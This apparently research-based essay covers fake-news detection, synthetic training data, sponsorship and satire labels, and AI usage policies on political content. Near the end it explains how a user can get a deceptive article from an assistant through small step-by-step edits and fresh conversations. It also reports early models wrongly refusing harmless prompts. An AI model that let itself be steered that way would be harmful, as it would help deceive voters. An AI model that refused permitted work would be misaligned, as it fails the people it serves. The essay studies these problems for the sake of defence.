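Machine style can be very easy for a detector to learn. Zellers and colleagues explain that a generator often picks each word from only the most likely candidates, such as those making up the top 96% of the probability, while people sometimes choose a word outside that range. If a person stays inside it 96% of the time, the chance of doing so for 100 words in a row is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%. A detector that can estimate these probabilities can therefore recognise a machine's article without assessing whether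 it is true. Grover's 92% score measured how well it told machine writing from human writing, and all the honest news in the test was written by humans.

Later experiments found the same errors as in the Measure K example. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on fake news written by people and by ChatGPT, but on real news written only by people. One detector, RoBERTa-Large, caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes, but it recognised only 24% of real articles as real after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. Adding paraphrased real news to the training data raised this to 91%, and raised the share of human-written fakes that the detector caught from 78% to 84%.

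Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) also produced the opposite error in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*. A detector trained on only machine-written fakes, with real news that was half human-written and half machine-written, caught only 26% of human-written fakes. A detector trained on only human-written fakes and machine-written real news caught only 4% of machine-written fakes.

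They also found that a detector trained only on human writing handled machine-written articles almost as well as human-written ones. They recommend training only on human writing when builders don't know how much machine-written news the detector will process. Otherwise, they recommend using a smaller share of machine-written articles in training than is expected in use. This weakens the case for large synthetic datasets, since the safest training set may contain no synthetic examples.

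The French collections would have the same flaw if they were used as training data, because the propaganda is machine-written and the newspaper articles are human-written. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes authorship with intent and type of outlet. But they also found leaked instructions on 50 of the 84 sites. One article included the model's checklist, which covered condemning President Macron, speaking well of Vladimir Putin and not mentioning other media. Quotations appeared in about 11% of the sentences in the propaganda and 32% in the newspapers. That gap is probably due in part to the instruction not to mention other media, and not only to machine style.

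*Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) calls recognising machine text an inadequate way to detect fake news now that many honest newsrooms use language models. It was a reasonable shortcut when few of them did.

### Crossing sponsorship with authorship

The researcher can repair the Measure K dataset by making authorship unrelated to the correct label. Suppose there are 125 fact sheets, each with a few facts about the measure, such as the $9 a month and the 120 miles of mains. From each sheet, a person writes a signed explainer and a Lantern story, and a language model does the same. That makes 500 texts, with 125 in each cell of the table above. Half of the human-written texts and half of the machine-written ones are now honest, so identifying who wrote a text doesn't help a detector classify it. All four texts from one sheet should go either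 into training or into testing, so that the test uses facts that weren't in the training data.

Keeping the facts constant prevents another shortcut. If the Lantern stories mentioned corruption more often than the explainers did, the detector could learn to flag texts about corruption.

Rewriting needs care because it can change facts. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025) describes a dataset in which the model could only lightly paraphrase real news, since freer rewriting might have made it false, but could rewrite fake news much more heavily. This protected the accuracy of the real articles, but it could also teach a detector to treat heavy rewriting as a sign of fake news. The Measure K researcher can instead allow the same amount of rewriting in every cell and check each text against its fact sheet.

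Once authorship and facts are balanced, most of the remaining difference is in the sponsor line, the byline and the name of the publication. Researchers commonly remove these when preparing text for training, but then an explainer and a Lantern story could have identical text and opposite labels, and no detector could separate them. The researcher has to keep these details and, if possible, add information about who owns the site. Even then, a detector that reads only the page can learn whether a sponsor is named, but not whether the name is true.

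### Parody and branded explainers as honest examples

If all the honest examples are ordinary news reports, a detector may learn to flag anything that doesn't read like one. It would then flag signed explainers, which are one-sided, and parody, which is false. Both therefore belong in the training data, labeled as honest.

Satire is hard for detectors to classify because it resembles false news. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting viral misinformation, lists emotional language, villains and claims that nobody could disprove as shared features. The tool scores texts for irony and marks highly ironic ones as uncertain, but it cannot tell irony from misinformation when a text also scores high on other warning signs. The paper presents this as a limit of any method that looks at wording without knowing the author's intent.

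*WISE* (2025) points out that classifiers trained to separate satire from real news often pick up fake news too. They have apparently learned what ordinary news looks like, which doesn't help them tell satire from fake news. The researchers tested ten models on this harder task, using 10,000 satirical and 10,000 fake items.

Some of the confusion starts with the labels. A widely used classification by Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher, lists satire as the least harmful of seven types of misinformation. According to *Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024), Wardle defended including satire because people use it to disguise false stories and conspiracy theories and keep fact-checkers away. Paul Horner's imitation of ABC News is one example. But a detector trained on data that gives all satire the same label as fake news will flag The Onion.

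A better training set would label the rain story as honest and the water-rationing hoax as deceptive, and would include some hoaxes with a satire notice in the footer. Otherwise the detector may learn to treat any text containing the word "satire" as safe, and a hoaxer could evade it by adding that word.

Detectors built for false news also work poorly on pink slime. When Shahriar and colleagues ran three fake-news detectors on pink-slime articles, 60% of the articles were flagged as fake by none of the detectors, and only 7% by all three.

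### Safeguards for synthetic data

Restricted access prevents casual copying and gives the researcher a record of who has the data, but it cannot stop a recipient from leaking it or an outsider from generating something similar. It also makes the results harder for other researchers to check. For Measure K, the researcher could release the stories only after the vote, when they would be nearly useless to either campaign.

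Marking a synthetic story can help people trace it if it leaks. The simplest mark is a line such as "Synthetic example, not a real report", but anyone can delete it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator leaves in its choice of words. As Icard and colleagues point out, it works only for someone with access to the generator, so it doesn't help against propagandists who run their own models. A researcher controls the generator and could add a watermark, though heavy rewriting may remove it.

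Marks can also ruin the training data. If only the deceptive stories contain the line or the watermark, the detector will learn to detect those marks instead of the deception. The researcher should keep written labels in a separate column and watermark the machine-written explainers as well as the machine-written Lantern stories.

Synthetic examples can attribute false statements to real people. Sittar and colleagues' model turned a report about Greta Thunberg's climate protests into one where she recommends a traditional tea break, and PropaNews contains made-up statements by real authorities. Using invented names and places limits the damage to real people if an example leaks. But invented names are as easy to replace with real ones here as in the novelist's reservoir report, and a detector may learn to associate them with deception unless the honest examples use them too.

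A limit on quantity keeps the number of synthetic stories small, and research gives some idea of how many are enough. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt needed only 844 articles in total, and Sittar and colleagues found no benefit in a synthetic share above 10%. A request for 500 Measure K stories is therefore plausible, but one for 50,000 would need a good explanation. However, a limit can't make the individual stories harmless.

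Some projects need no synthetic propaganda. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) gave an existing language model a written definition and had it label 673,127 posts from a social network for AI agents. Two experts checked a sample of 800 posts, and the model agreed with them on propaganda about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) looked for coordinated timing and repeated wording across channels, without trying to determine whether a person or a machine wrote each message.

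The controlled-use view is therefore most convincing when the researcher can explain why real examples are unsuitable and how the fakes fit into the dataset. Five hundred deceptive stories without honest ones for comparison are only half of a training set. A researcher building a working detector also needs signed explainers and parodies, some of them machine-written, which someone planning to publish the deceptive stories does not need.

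## Do readers notice labels, and do labels survive copying?

A sponsor's name, or a label that a researcher adds to synthetic stories in case they leak, helps only the readers who notice it. A parody is likewise harmless only if its readers recognize it as parody. In experiments, most readers miss the labels on articles that look like news, and many labels disappear when people share the article.

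These failures don't always make the writer dishonest. If Yes on K picks a label it knows readers will overlook, that counts against the committee's honesty. But the committee has done nothing wrong if a stranger crops a clear label out of a screenshot, even though the cropped image may mislead just as many people.

### Advertising that looks like news

The best evidence comes from native advertising, which is paid content in the format of the news around it. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In one, 242 people saw a page with two stories, one of them an advertisement quoting an executive of a made-up company. Only 17 (7%) identified it as advertising. Participants were seven times more likely to identify it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored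 content" than when it used "brand voice" or "presented by".

In the other experiment, which tracked eye movements, 40% of viewers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle. But only 17% recognised the article as an advertisement, so many people must have looked at the label without taking in what it meant.

The eye-tracking results are in some tension with the FTC staff's preference for a label at the headline. But a label halfway down the article comes too late for readers who are deciding whether to click. Yes on K could put labels in both places.

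Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, showed 800 American adults an article about mobile banking. Most of them saw it as a native advertisement for Bank of America, on a page from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal or Vox. Only 9% of these readers recognised it as advertising. The share depended on the label:

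| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the named sponsor | 12.0% |
| Appearance | Pale grey type | 5.5% |
| | Larger type on a red box | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The difference for the logo could be due to chance. Wording had the largest effect, but even with the clearest wording, 88% of readers did not recognise the advertisement.

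The true figures may be somewhat higher. Participants had to say whether the page contained any advertising, and then where they had seen it. Some may have known that Bank of America paid for the article but thought that "advertising" meant banners.

These results matter for the sponsor's honesty as well as for harm, because a sponsor can read them before choosing a label. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence from Mara Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising* that publishers made labels less prominent after advertisers worried that readers would recognise them too easily. An advertiser who asks for a less prominent label wants readers to misunderstand what they are reading. If Yes on K knew these figures and still labelled its explainer "partner content", it couldn't reasonably claim to have told readers who wrote it.

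Native advertising is harder to recognise on a phone. Amazeen (2021), in *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era*, asked some participants to read an article carefully to the end and told them to expect questions about its source. These participants recognised native advertising more often, but not by enough to offset the extra effort of reading on a phone.

People recognise advertising much more often where they expect it. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, an experiment with 3,149 secondary-school students, 65% recognised sponsored content that had no disclosure. Partial disclosure raised the share to 69% and full disclosure to 80%. The explainer on the Yes on K website is probably closer to this case than to the banking article, because visitors to a campaign's site expect campaigning. The same explainer in a newspaper would need a much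 stronger label.

### Whether readers discount a named sponsor

*The Future of Energy?* gives some reason to doubt that readers discount an argument when they know its sponsor. In the experiment, 1,045 Americans saw social media posts, most of them with an ExxonMobil advertisement that had run on the New York Times website and was about making fuel from algae. The advertisement did not mention that the company's target for algae fuel equaled only 0.2% of its refinery capacity.

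Some participants also saw the line "Paid Post by ExxonMobil". According to a summary from the University of Cambridge, this more than doubled their chance of recognising the advertisement. But they were just as likely as other participants to agree that companies like ExxonMobil "are investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly".

A warning beforehand worked better. Some participants first read a made-up post in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned people about online misinformation. They were less likely to accept the advertisement's misleading claims, although the advertisement still influenced them.

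The sponsor's name may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Suppose it raised recognition from 10% to 25%, and the extra readers who recognised the advertisement became 10 percentage points less likely to agree with it. Agreement in the whole group would then fall by only 1.5 points. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 209 people, far too few to detect that change.

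An explainer signed by the Yes on K committee may persuade nearly as many people as an unsigned one, which weakens the case for labels as a protection against harm. That doesn't make the committee dishonest, because the signature gave readers a fair chance to discount the argument.

Readers who recognise an advertisement seem to find its publisher less credible as a result, which gives publishers some reason to fear clear labels. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, these readers rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among readers who missed the advertisement. Recognition may not have caused the whole difference, since the people who recognised the advertisement also tended to be younger and better educated.

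### Pink-slime sites beside real local papers

Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, led a study in which people looked at real local news sites and algorithmically generated imitations. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*, 46% preferred the imitation. Other participants first received a tip sheet telling them to check bylines and look for information about the site. They used the advice, but 41% still preferred the imitation.

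Gallagher (2026) writes in *What is Pink Slime?* that the Yale research found people often trust such sites more than real ones. The 46% figure supports a weaker claim, because it measures preference, not trust, and is less than half. A reader may prefer a site because it lacks intrusive advertisements and still suspect something is wrong with it, so the tip sheet's small effect doesn't show that readers who kept their preference were fooled.

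In the *Tow Center audience study* (Tow Center for Digital Journalism, 2022), 90 people used sites from Metric Media and related networks for six days without knowing that anyone had accused the sites of partisanship. More than a third began with a good impression, often because a site looked professional or had no paywall. By the end, more than two-thirds had a bad impression, mostly because the sites rarely published anything new or relevant.

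Their views on bias were more favourable. A very narrow majority rated the coverage as fair and balanced, and some took the many figures in the automated stories as a sign of neutrality. This padding therefore made the stories more credible to some readers, as the missing-horse advertisement did for Franklin's hoax newspaper in 1782.

Most participants did not look for their site's owner until the researchers asked them to. Many then found only a company name, or nothing. None of those who considered their site trustworthy, fair and unbiased indicated that this lack of information changed their assessment.

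The sample was small and unrepresentative, and few real visitors would return to such a site for six days. Someone who follows a link from Facebook may see only one page, so the participants' good first impressions are probably a better guide to ordinary use than their bad final ones.

A local name is also an effective disguise. Peterson, Darr and colleagues (2025), in *Can Americans' trust in local news be trusted?*, found that people trust unfamiliar outlets more when the name contains a local cue. When people judged digital sources covering their own community, they trusted unreliable sources that signalled a local focus more than better sources that did not. The choice of name is therefore a matter of honesty, because whoever sets up the Riverbend Lantern chooses its name and gains trust from it.

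Readers can use information about a source, but often need a reminder to do so. Nieman Lab (2017) reported on an experiment in which removing the source from news posts did not affect how accurate people thought the posts were. *Unbundling digital media literacy tips* (2026) found that tips drawing attention to the source helped people tell accurate posts from inaccurate ones, while tips encouraging general scepticism did not. The source was an unusually good guide to accuracy in those posts, so the tips might help less elsewhere.

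Audience size affects only how much harm is done. The Medill Local News Initiative's *As 'pink slime' aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023) discussed a Stanford study that found little audience for pink-slime sites, even though there are many of them. However, *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* pooled five studies and found that unfamiliar outlets influenced the people who read them about as much as mainstream outlets did, even when those people preferred to avoid unfamiliar outlets.

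Paid promotion can put an unfamiliar site in front of those people, so the low traffic is only partly reassuring. A fake newspaper is also equally dishonest regardless of how many people read it.

### Belief in claims that began as satire

Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2022), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, analysed 2019 surveys of 480 Democrats and Republicans. Every two weeks for six months, participants rated ten false claims from stories that were popular on Facebook. Of the 120 claims, 48 came from satire, including one that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had pretended not to speak English to avoid questions about her climate plan.

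On average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for the other false claims. The most widely believed satirical claim reached about 16%.

Some of these answers were probably insincere or careless. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, an average of 4% of people chose "definitely true" for false statements that the researchers had made up. If the same share applied in 2019, sincere belief would be closer to 3% for satire and 5% for other falsehoods.

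Participants read plain restatements of the claims, without the original headline, picture or source, so the study doesn't show how many people mistake satire for news. Somebody who believed the Ocasio-Cortez claim might never have seen the joke, and might have recognised it at once on a satire site. The figures are therefore evidence about the harm a false claim can do once it circulates, but they provide little evidence about whether the satirist's pretence was open.

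More people believed claims from stories with more Facebook engagement, and the link was stronger for satire. At around 50,000 likes, shares and comments, people were no longer more likely to disbelieve satirical claims than other falsehoods.

Popularity may have made the claims more convincing, or people may have shared the most believable jokes. If believable jokes spread further, satirists who live on advertising have a financial reason to write them. Paul Horner had the same reason, and acting on it would reflect on a writer's honesty.

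### Satire flags and repeated headlines

*Flagging false Facebook posts as satire helps reduce belief* (2019) describes two experiments by R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen, with 218 and 610 participants. In the smaller one, people rated two false claims: that millions of illegal votes were cast in the 2016 election and that Russia had altered the vote count. Two weeks later they saw Facebook posts making the same claims.

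Some posts had a flag saying that fact-checkers disputed the claim, some that other users did, and some that the post came from a humour, parody or hoax site. Only the humour flag reduced belief, and it also made people less willing to share the posts. The larger experiment had the same general results.

Garrett suspects that the humour flag worked because it explained why the claim was false. That's plausible, and it suggests that "Satire" could help a confused reader of the rain story more than "Disputed" would. But the researchers wrote the posts themselves, and the claims were ordinary political falsehoods, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to an actual joke. The flag also mentioned hoaxes, so some participants may have rejected the claims because they thought somebody was trying to fool them.

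Repetition can make satirical headlines seem truer. *Medium of mass misinformation* (Lin, 2022) reports two experiments with 316 people, who first rated how interesting they found a set of headlines, half real and half satirical. Two days later, they rated how true a mix of old and new headlines seemed. They rated the headlines they had seen before as truer, by a little under 0.2 points on a six-point scale. The effect was about the same for satire as for real news in one experiment and slightly smaller for satire in the other.

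An increase of 0.2 points rarely turns disbelief into belief. On average, participants still rated satirical headlines as more likely false than true. They rated real headlines the same way, which suggests that seeing so many odd headlines had made them suspicious of all the headlines.

In the larger experiment, some participants first read a warning that certain headlines were satirical and therefore false. The warning made no detectable difference. This need not conflict with Garrett and Poulsen's result, because their flag was attached to a particular post and was visible when people judged it. Lin's warning covered the whole list without identifying any headline, and people had two days to forget it. An "about" page that describes a whole site as satire is more like Lin's warning.

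The 51 undergraduates in Lin's study gave real headlines an average rating of 3.35 and satirical ones 3.24, a difference that could be due to chance. Lin chose fairly plausible satire and removed the outlets' names. The result fits the concern that whether people recognize deadpan jokes depends heavily on where they read them.

Readers may soon forget even a famous outlet's name. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, about 40% of people who had just read an article on a newspaper's page could pick the newspaper from a list of five outlets. For Vox, the figure was 27%. A reader of The Onion may likewise remember a claim a few days later but forget where it came from.

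### False facts from fiction

Readers can learn false information from a story even when they know it is invented. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories that got some facts about the world right and others wrong. On a later general-knowledge test, people who had read a wrong version were more likely to give it as the answer. They also tended to think they had known it before reading the story.

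Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to prevent this in *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006). Warning readers that the stories might contain errors did not help. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not remove it. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that a fictional story's influence on people's beliefs can grow over the following two weeks.

These experiments give little reason to call novelists dishonest. Nobody who reads about the Calder Reservoir in a novel will conclude that Port Ansel exists. The risk is in the background details. If an official in the story advises residents to boil the water to remove arsenic, some readers may remember that as fact, although boiling doesn't remove arsenic. The notice "This is a work of fiction" on the copyright page doesn't help them spot the error, because novels also contain many true details.

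A careful novelist would correct the advice, or have another character contradict it. Getting it wrong by accident is not deception. But if a bottled-water company had paid for a false claim about tap water, the novel would contain disguised advocacy that most readers would never think to question.

### How labels disappear

Publishers themselves leave out many labels when they promote native advertisements. *Sharing Native Advertising on Twitter* analysed three years of tweets linking to such articles from leading US news publishers. The articles usually carried a disclosure on the publisher's own site, but more than half of the Twitter cards (the previews shown with a link) had none. More than three-quarters of the sample came from the Wall Street Journal and Business Insider, so the rate may differ at other publishers.

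*Sponsorship Disclosures of Native Advertising* examined 83 advertisements from popular news sites and also found more disclosure problems after the ads were republished on social media. Some labels were already unclear before republication because publishers had invented their own terms for paid content.

A missing label on a publisher's own preview is relevant to whether the publisher is being honest, because the publisher controls what the preview contains. The same applies to Yes on K when it posts its explainer on Facebook.

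Writers have little control over later copies of their work. If each new copy of an article, such as a screenshot or a pasted extract, had an even chance of keeping the label, only one copy in eight would still have it after three rounds of copying. People rarely restore a lost label, because someone who receives an unlabelled screenshot has no reason to think anything is missing.

The fake Kamala Harris advertisement lost its "PARODY" label when Elon Musk shared it. A mark inside the video would have survived the sharing. Writers can't stop someone who is determined to crop out a label, but they can put it in the part that people are most likely to copy.

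### AI search tools

AI search tools remove nearly everything except the claim when they copy a text. A chatbot that summarises the rain story may keep the council's 6–1 vote but leave out the site's name, the comic tone and Misty Gutters.

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised people to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a satirical article in The Onion. Google explained that a geological software company had republished the article on its website, and that this was one of the few pages that dealt with the question. The AI system therefore found the article outside the satirical site where it first appeared. Google later said it had limited the use of satire in these summaries.

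Correcting a story at its source may not help either. Ben Black, who runs a community news site in Cwmbran, Wales, published an April Fools' story in 2020 claiming the town had a record number of roundabouts, and changed the wording the same day to make the joke clear. In 2025 he found Google's AI repeating the claim as fact.

Neither writer was dishonest, since people who read the originals in their usual place had a fair chance of getting the joke. Pink slime is different because it never had an honest label. When ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon's network in NPR's test, it passed on a disguise that the sites' creators had built. A link to the source gives readers little protection here, because it leads to a site that looks like a local newspaper.

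NPR counted citations, so its test doesn't show how many voters saw such answers or believed them. An AI tool could also do better than a human reader by looking up who owns a site before citing it, which most of the Tow Center's participants never thought to do.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

Most of these studies measure either recognition or belief, and few follow a label through several rounds of copying. An experiment on Measure K could do all three. The researchers would invent the city as well as the measure, to avoid influencing a real vote, and give everyone the same explainer with one of four labels:

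- no label
- the committee's name in the footer
- its name above the headline
- its name in the headline itself

Each participant would see the explainer in one of four forms: the original page, a feed preview, a screenshot from a friend or an AI tool's answer. The researchers would produce the last three by ordinary copying, without trying to preserve the label. That makes 16 groups. Detecting a rise in recognition from 10% to 20%, with the usual error rates, would take about 200 people per group, or 3,200 in all. Detecting a difference between 9% and 12% would take about 1,600 per group.

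Participants would say who they thought had written the text and how likely Measure K was to be a good plan. The researchers would then reveal the author and ask about the plan again. If people lowered their estimate, the label would have failed to give them information that mattered to them. If they had already known who the author was and their estimate was still as high as among people who saw no label, the sponsor view would be wrong about how readers use a name.

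Poulsen and colleagues asked participants only whether they believed the claim. A study using the rain story should ask whether the council really voted for the charge and, separately, whether the writer meant participants to believe it. Asking both questions again two weeks later would show whether people remember the vote but forget that it was a joke.

Such an experiment could show what a writer may reasonably expect readers to notice, but not what the writer wants. For some evidence of intent, the researchers could show campaign staff the results and ask them to choose a label for their next explainer. If a committee still chose the footer after seeing that almost nobody noticed it, it would struggle to explain the choice as an oversight.

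## Can an AI system tell from the request?

An AI assistant has to decide whether to write a text before anyone has chosen a label for it or a place to publish it. The request "Write a 600-word article on why the city needs Measure K, in a neutral news style" could come from the Yes on K committee while it prepares a signed explainer, or from the person setting up the Riverbend Lantern. The two articles differ in whose name goes on them, where they appear and how many people receive them, but none of this is in the request.

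According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the assistant rarely knows a user's intentions, what will happen to the text afterwards or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

A better model can pick up subtler hints in the wording, and one with web search can look up who owns a site the user mentions. But if an honest user and a deceptive one send the same words, an assistant that has only those words must treat them alike.

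### What the Measure K requests give away

The deceptive requests in the five Measure K pairs are unusually candid, so the assistant can decline them on the wording alone. One asks it to leave the committee out of a story, and another asks for a report "to post as real". Some real users are just as candid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Bangladesh who ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

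More careful users would leave such things out. Honest users often don't state their purpose either, because they see no reason to. The table assumes that a user has said only what to write and that the assistant can ask one question.

| Request | What the wording shows | One useful question | What the assistant still can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Which side it takes | What name should go above the headline? | Whether the name stays there, and whether the user speaks for the committee |
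| Survey | How many questions there are, how balanced they are and whether they cover age or party | How many people will you call, and how will you choose them? | How many people the callers reach, and whether anyone analyses the answers |
| Joke report | How absurd it is, and whether it names real people | Where will it appear? | Whether the user also posts it somewhere else |
| Novelist's report | Whether the town and the agencies are real | What is happening in the scene? | Whether the novel exists |
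| 500 fake stories | The quantity, and whether honest examples go with them | What will the detector compare them with? | Who gets the files |

The survey gives the assistant the most evidence, because a questionnaire shows much of the survey's design. The assistant can check a draft against several of AAPOR's criteria, though not the one about the number of calls.

The other requests are easier to disguise because supporting details are so easy to invent. A push pollster who adds a question about age pays for extra time on every call. But a user who wants 500 fake stories can also request 500 signed explainers and discard them, and another model could write a plausible chapter of a nonexistent novel in under a minute. Supporting details are therefore weaker evidence in a chat than in a polling firm's budget.

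### Anthropic's rules since 2024

Anthropic at first avoided the problem by banning both open and disguised advocacy. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, barred users from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position" and from lobbying officials. A signed Yes on K explainer broke that rule as clearly as a story in the Lantern did. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes enforcement that combined automated systems with human review and could end in a suspended account.

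The ban was easy to apply because nobody had to know who would sign the text, but it also blocked honest work. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users said the ban limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the company prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that targeted voters. The assistant could now write Yes on K's explainer, but it had to work out which explainers were deceptive.

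Anthropic published its current *Usage Policy* on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November, according to Search Engine Journal. The policy now has a section on deceptive campaigns, which forbids users to "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of content meant to influence public opinion, to create fake media outlets, or to spread content through sites that only seem independent. It also forbids planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. The Kalamazoo Beacon's network became such a source for ChatGPT, whether or not its creators intended this.

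Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic told users its earlier rules already covered fake accounts and fake news sites, but in scattered places. The new section is close to the view that the sponsor must be named. It fits the Lantern very well but is harder to apply to the other formats.

A message test conceals its sponsor from respondents, so an assistant that applied the sponsorship rule mechanically would refuse to write one. But the rule covers content "intended to influence public opinion", and a real message test is meant to measure opinion. The assistant therefore has to judge the survey's purpose to decide whether the rule applies.

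Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation and fake personas. It doesn't specify whether a comedy site's name is enough disclosure or the story itself needs a label, a point on which The Onion and California disagreed. A separate rule bans content that falsely appears to come from a real official or news outlet, including fabricated statements. That rule has no exemption for satire, though a recognisable joke arguably doesn't "falsely appear" to come from anyone. If the comedian invents a quotation for the real water commissioner, whether the rule applies depends on how recognisable the joke is.

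The detector researcher has the least protection. The 2024 policy barred users from creating "and" disseminating misleading information about a person or group, so that rule didn't cover a fake story that stayed in a training set, although another rule banned generating fake media. The current policy bans creating "or" disseminating such information. Read literally, this covers a synthetic example as soon as Claude writes it. The disinformation section has no explicit exception for authorised research, unlike the computer security section.

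Anthropic's policy also bans training an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows training for specialised tools that don't compete with the company's own models, such as "content categorization systems", which describes a pink-slime detector fairly well. But the same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which might include labelled examples, so a careful researcher would ask for written permission.

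The previous policy treated automatic publishing of journalistic content as a high-risk use, with extra requirements for professional review and disclosure. The new list of high-risk uses leaves it out, and Search Engine Journal notes that the company's post about the changes doesn't explain why. The new policy still prohibits an automated local news site from hiding its sponsor.

### OpenAI's rules

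OpenAI's rules on campaigning depend mainly on scale. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, as well as deceit and impersonation. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the restriction can apply to Measure K.

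Under these rules, Yes on K may use ChatGPT for internal memos, summaries of its polling and a speech that a person will give. The campaign may not use it to create campaign emails, texts, social media posts or messages for particular groups of voters, even if someone reviews each message before sending it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed the ban in an update two weeks before the US midterm elections, but listed "everyday writing" among permitted campaign uses.

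A single signed explainer for the committee's website is therefore a borderline case. It might count as everyday writing, but fifty versions for Facebook would not, even if the committee clearly signed each one. Like Anthropic's old ban, this rule means the company doesn't have to guess at motives, but it also blocks some honest work. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

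OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lets the assistant write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is general. It rules out content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, such as a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention political content.

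ChatGPT may therefore write an argument for Measure K that the user isn't allowed to send to 50,000 voters. The Model Spec deliberately leaves spam and similar abuses mainly to system-level safeguards, because they depend on what people do with a text after the model has written it.

It also tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a request is unclear and nothing else forbids it, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It gives no reason, but one of its examples suggests a good one. A user describes himself, including his age and his two daughters, and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. If the assistant tailored its arguments to him, anyone could get a manipulative message by pretending to be its target. Relying on users' stated motives would have the same weakness, because users can lie about those too.

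OpenAI's rule on training data is clearer than Anthropic's. It bans using outputs to build models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own, and a small pink-slime detector isn't an alternative to ChatGPT. A reviewer might still see the 500 fake stories as deceptive. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, and a researcher with a written plan for the dataset could submit it for approval.

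### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. The models were supposed to refuse the harmful requests and comply with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did so every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which works out to one mistake in 600.

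These very good scores show that the models don't simply refuse anything political. They are less informative about lookalikes, because a request for false voting information is worded differently from a request for a campaign speech, whereas the hard cases on Measure K are worded alike. It is unclear from the test's description whether any of its pairs were that similar.

A model with a perfect score on 300 legitimate requests may still wrongly refuse others. If it wrongly refused 1% of such requests, it would have about a 5% chance of answering all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the test can rule out a false refusal rate much above 1%, but not one slightly below it.

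The same models did worse when the deception was spread over a conversation. In simulated influence operations, in which a user moved step by step as a real operator might, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an operator who made seven attempts would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and Anthropic adds monitoring once a model is in use.

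A longer conversation should in principle give the assistant more evidence. A user might ask for an explainer, then a more neutral tone, then a reporter's byline, and finally the removal of the committee's name. By the last message, the purpose is fairly clear. But each step is a small edit to a text the assistant has already agreed to write, and the user can start a new conversation before making the request that would reveal the purpose. That conversation would contain only an unsigned article and a request to add "By Staff reporter".

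Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models at the time refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure ability, only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that even these models would need substantial human direction. It has since released newer models, whose refusals and abilities may differ.

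### False refusals and the base rate

Early language models often refused harmless requests because of a single alarming word. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a test of 250 harmless prompts, including a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, with its developer's standard instructions, fully refused 38% of them. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write 80,000 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. They found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

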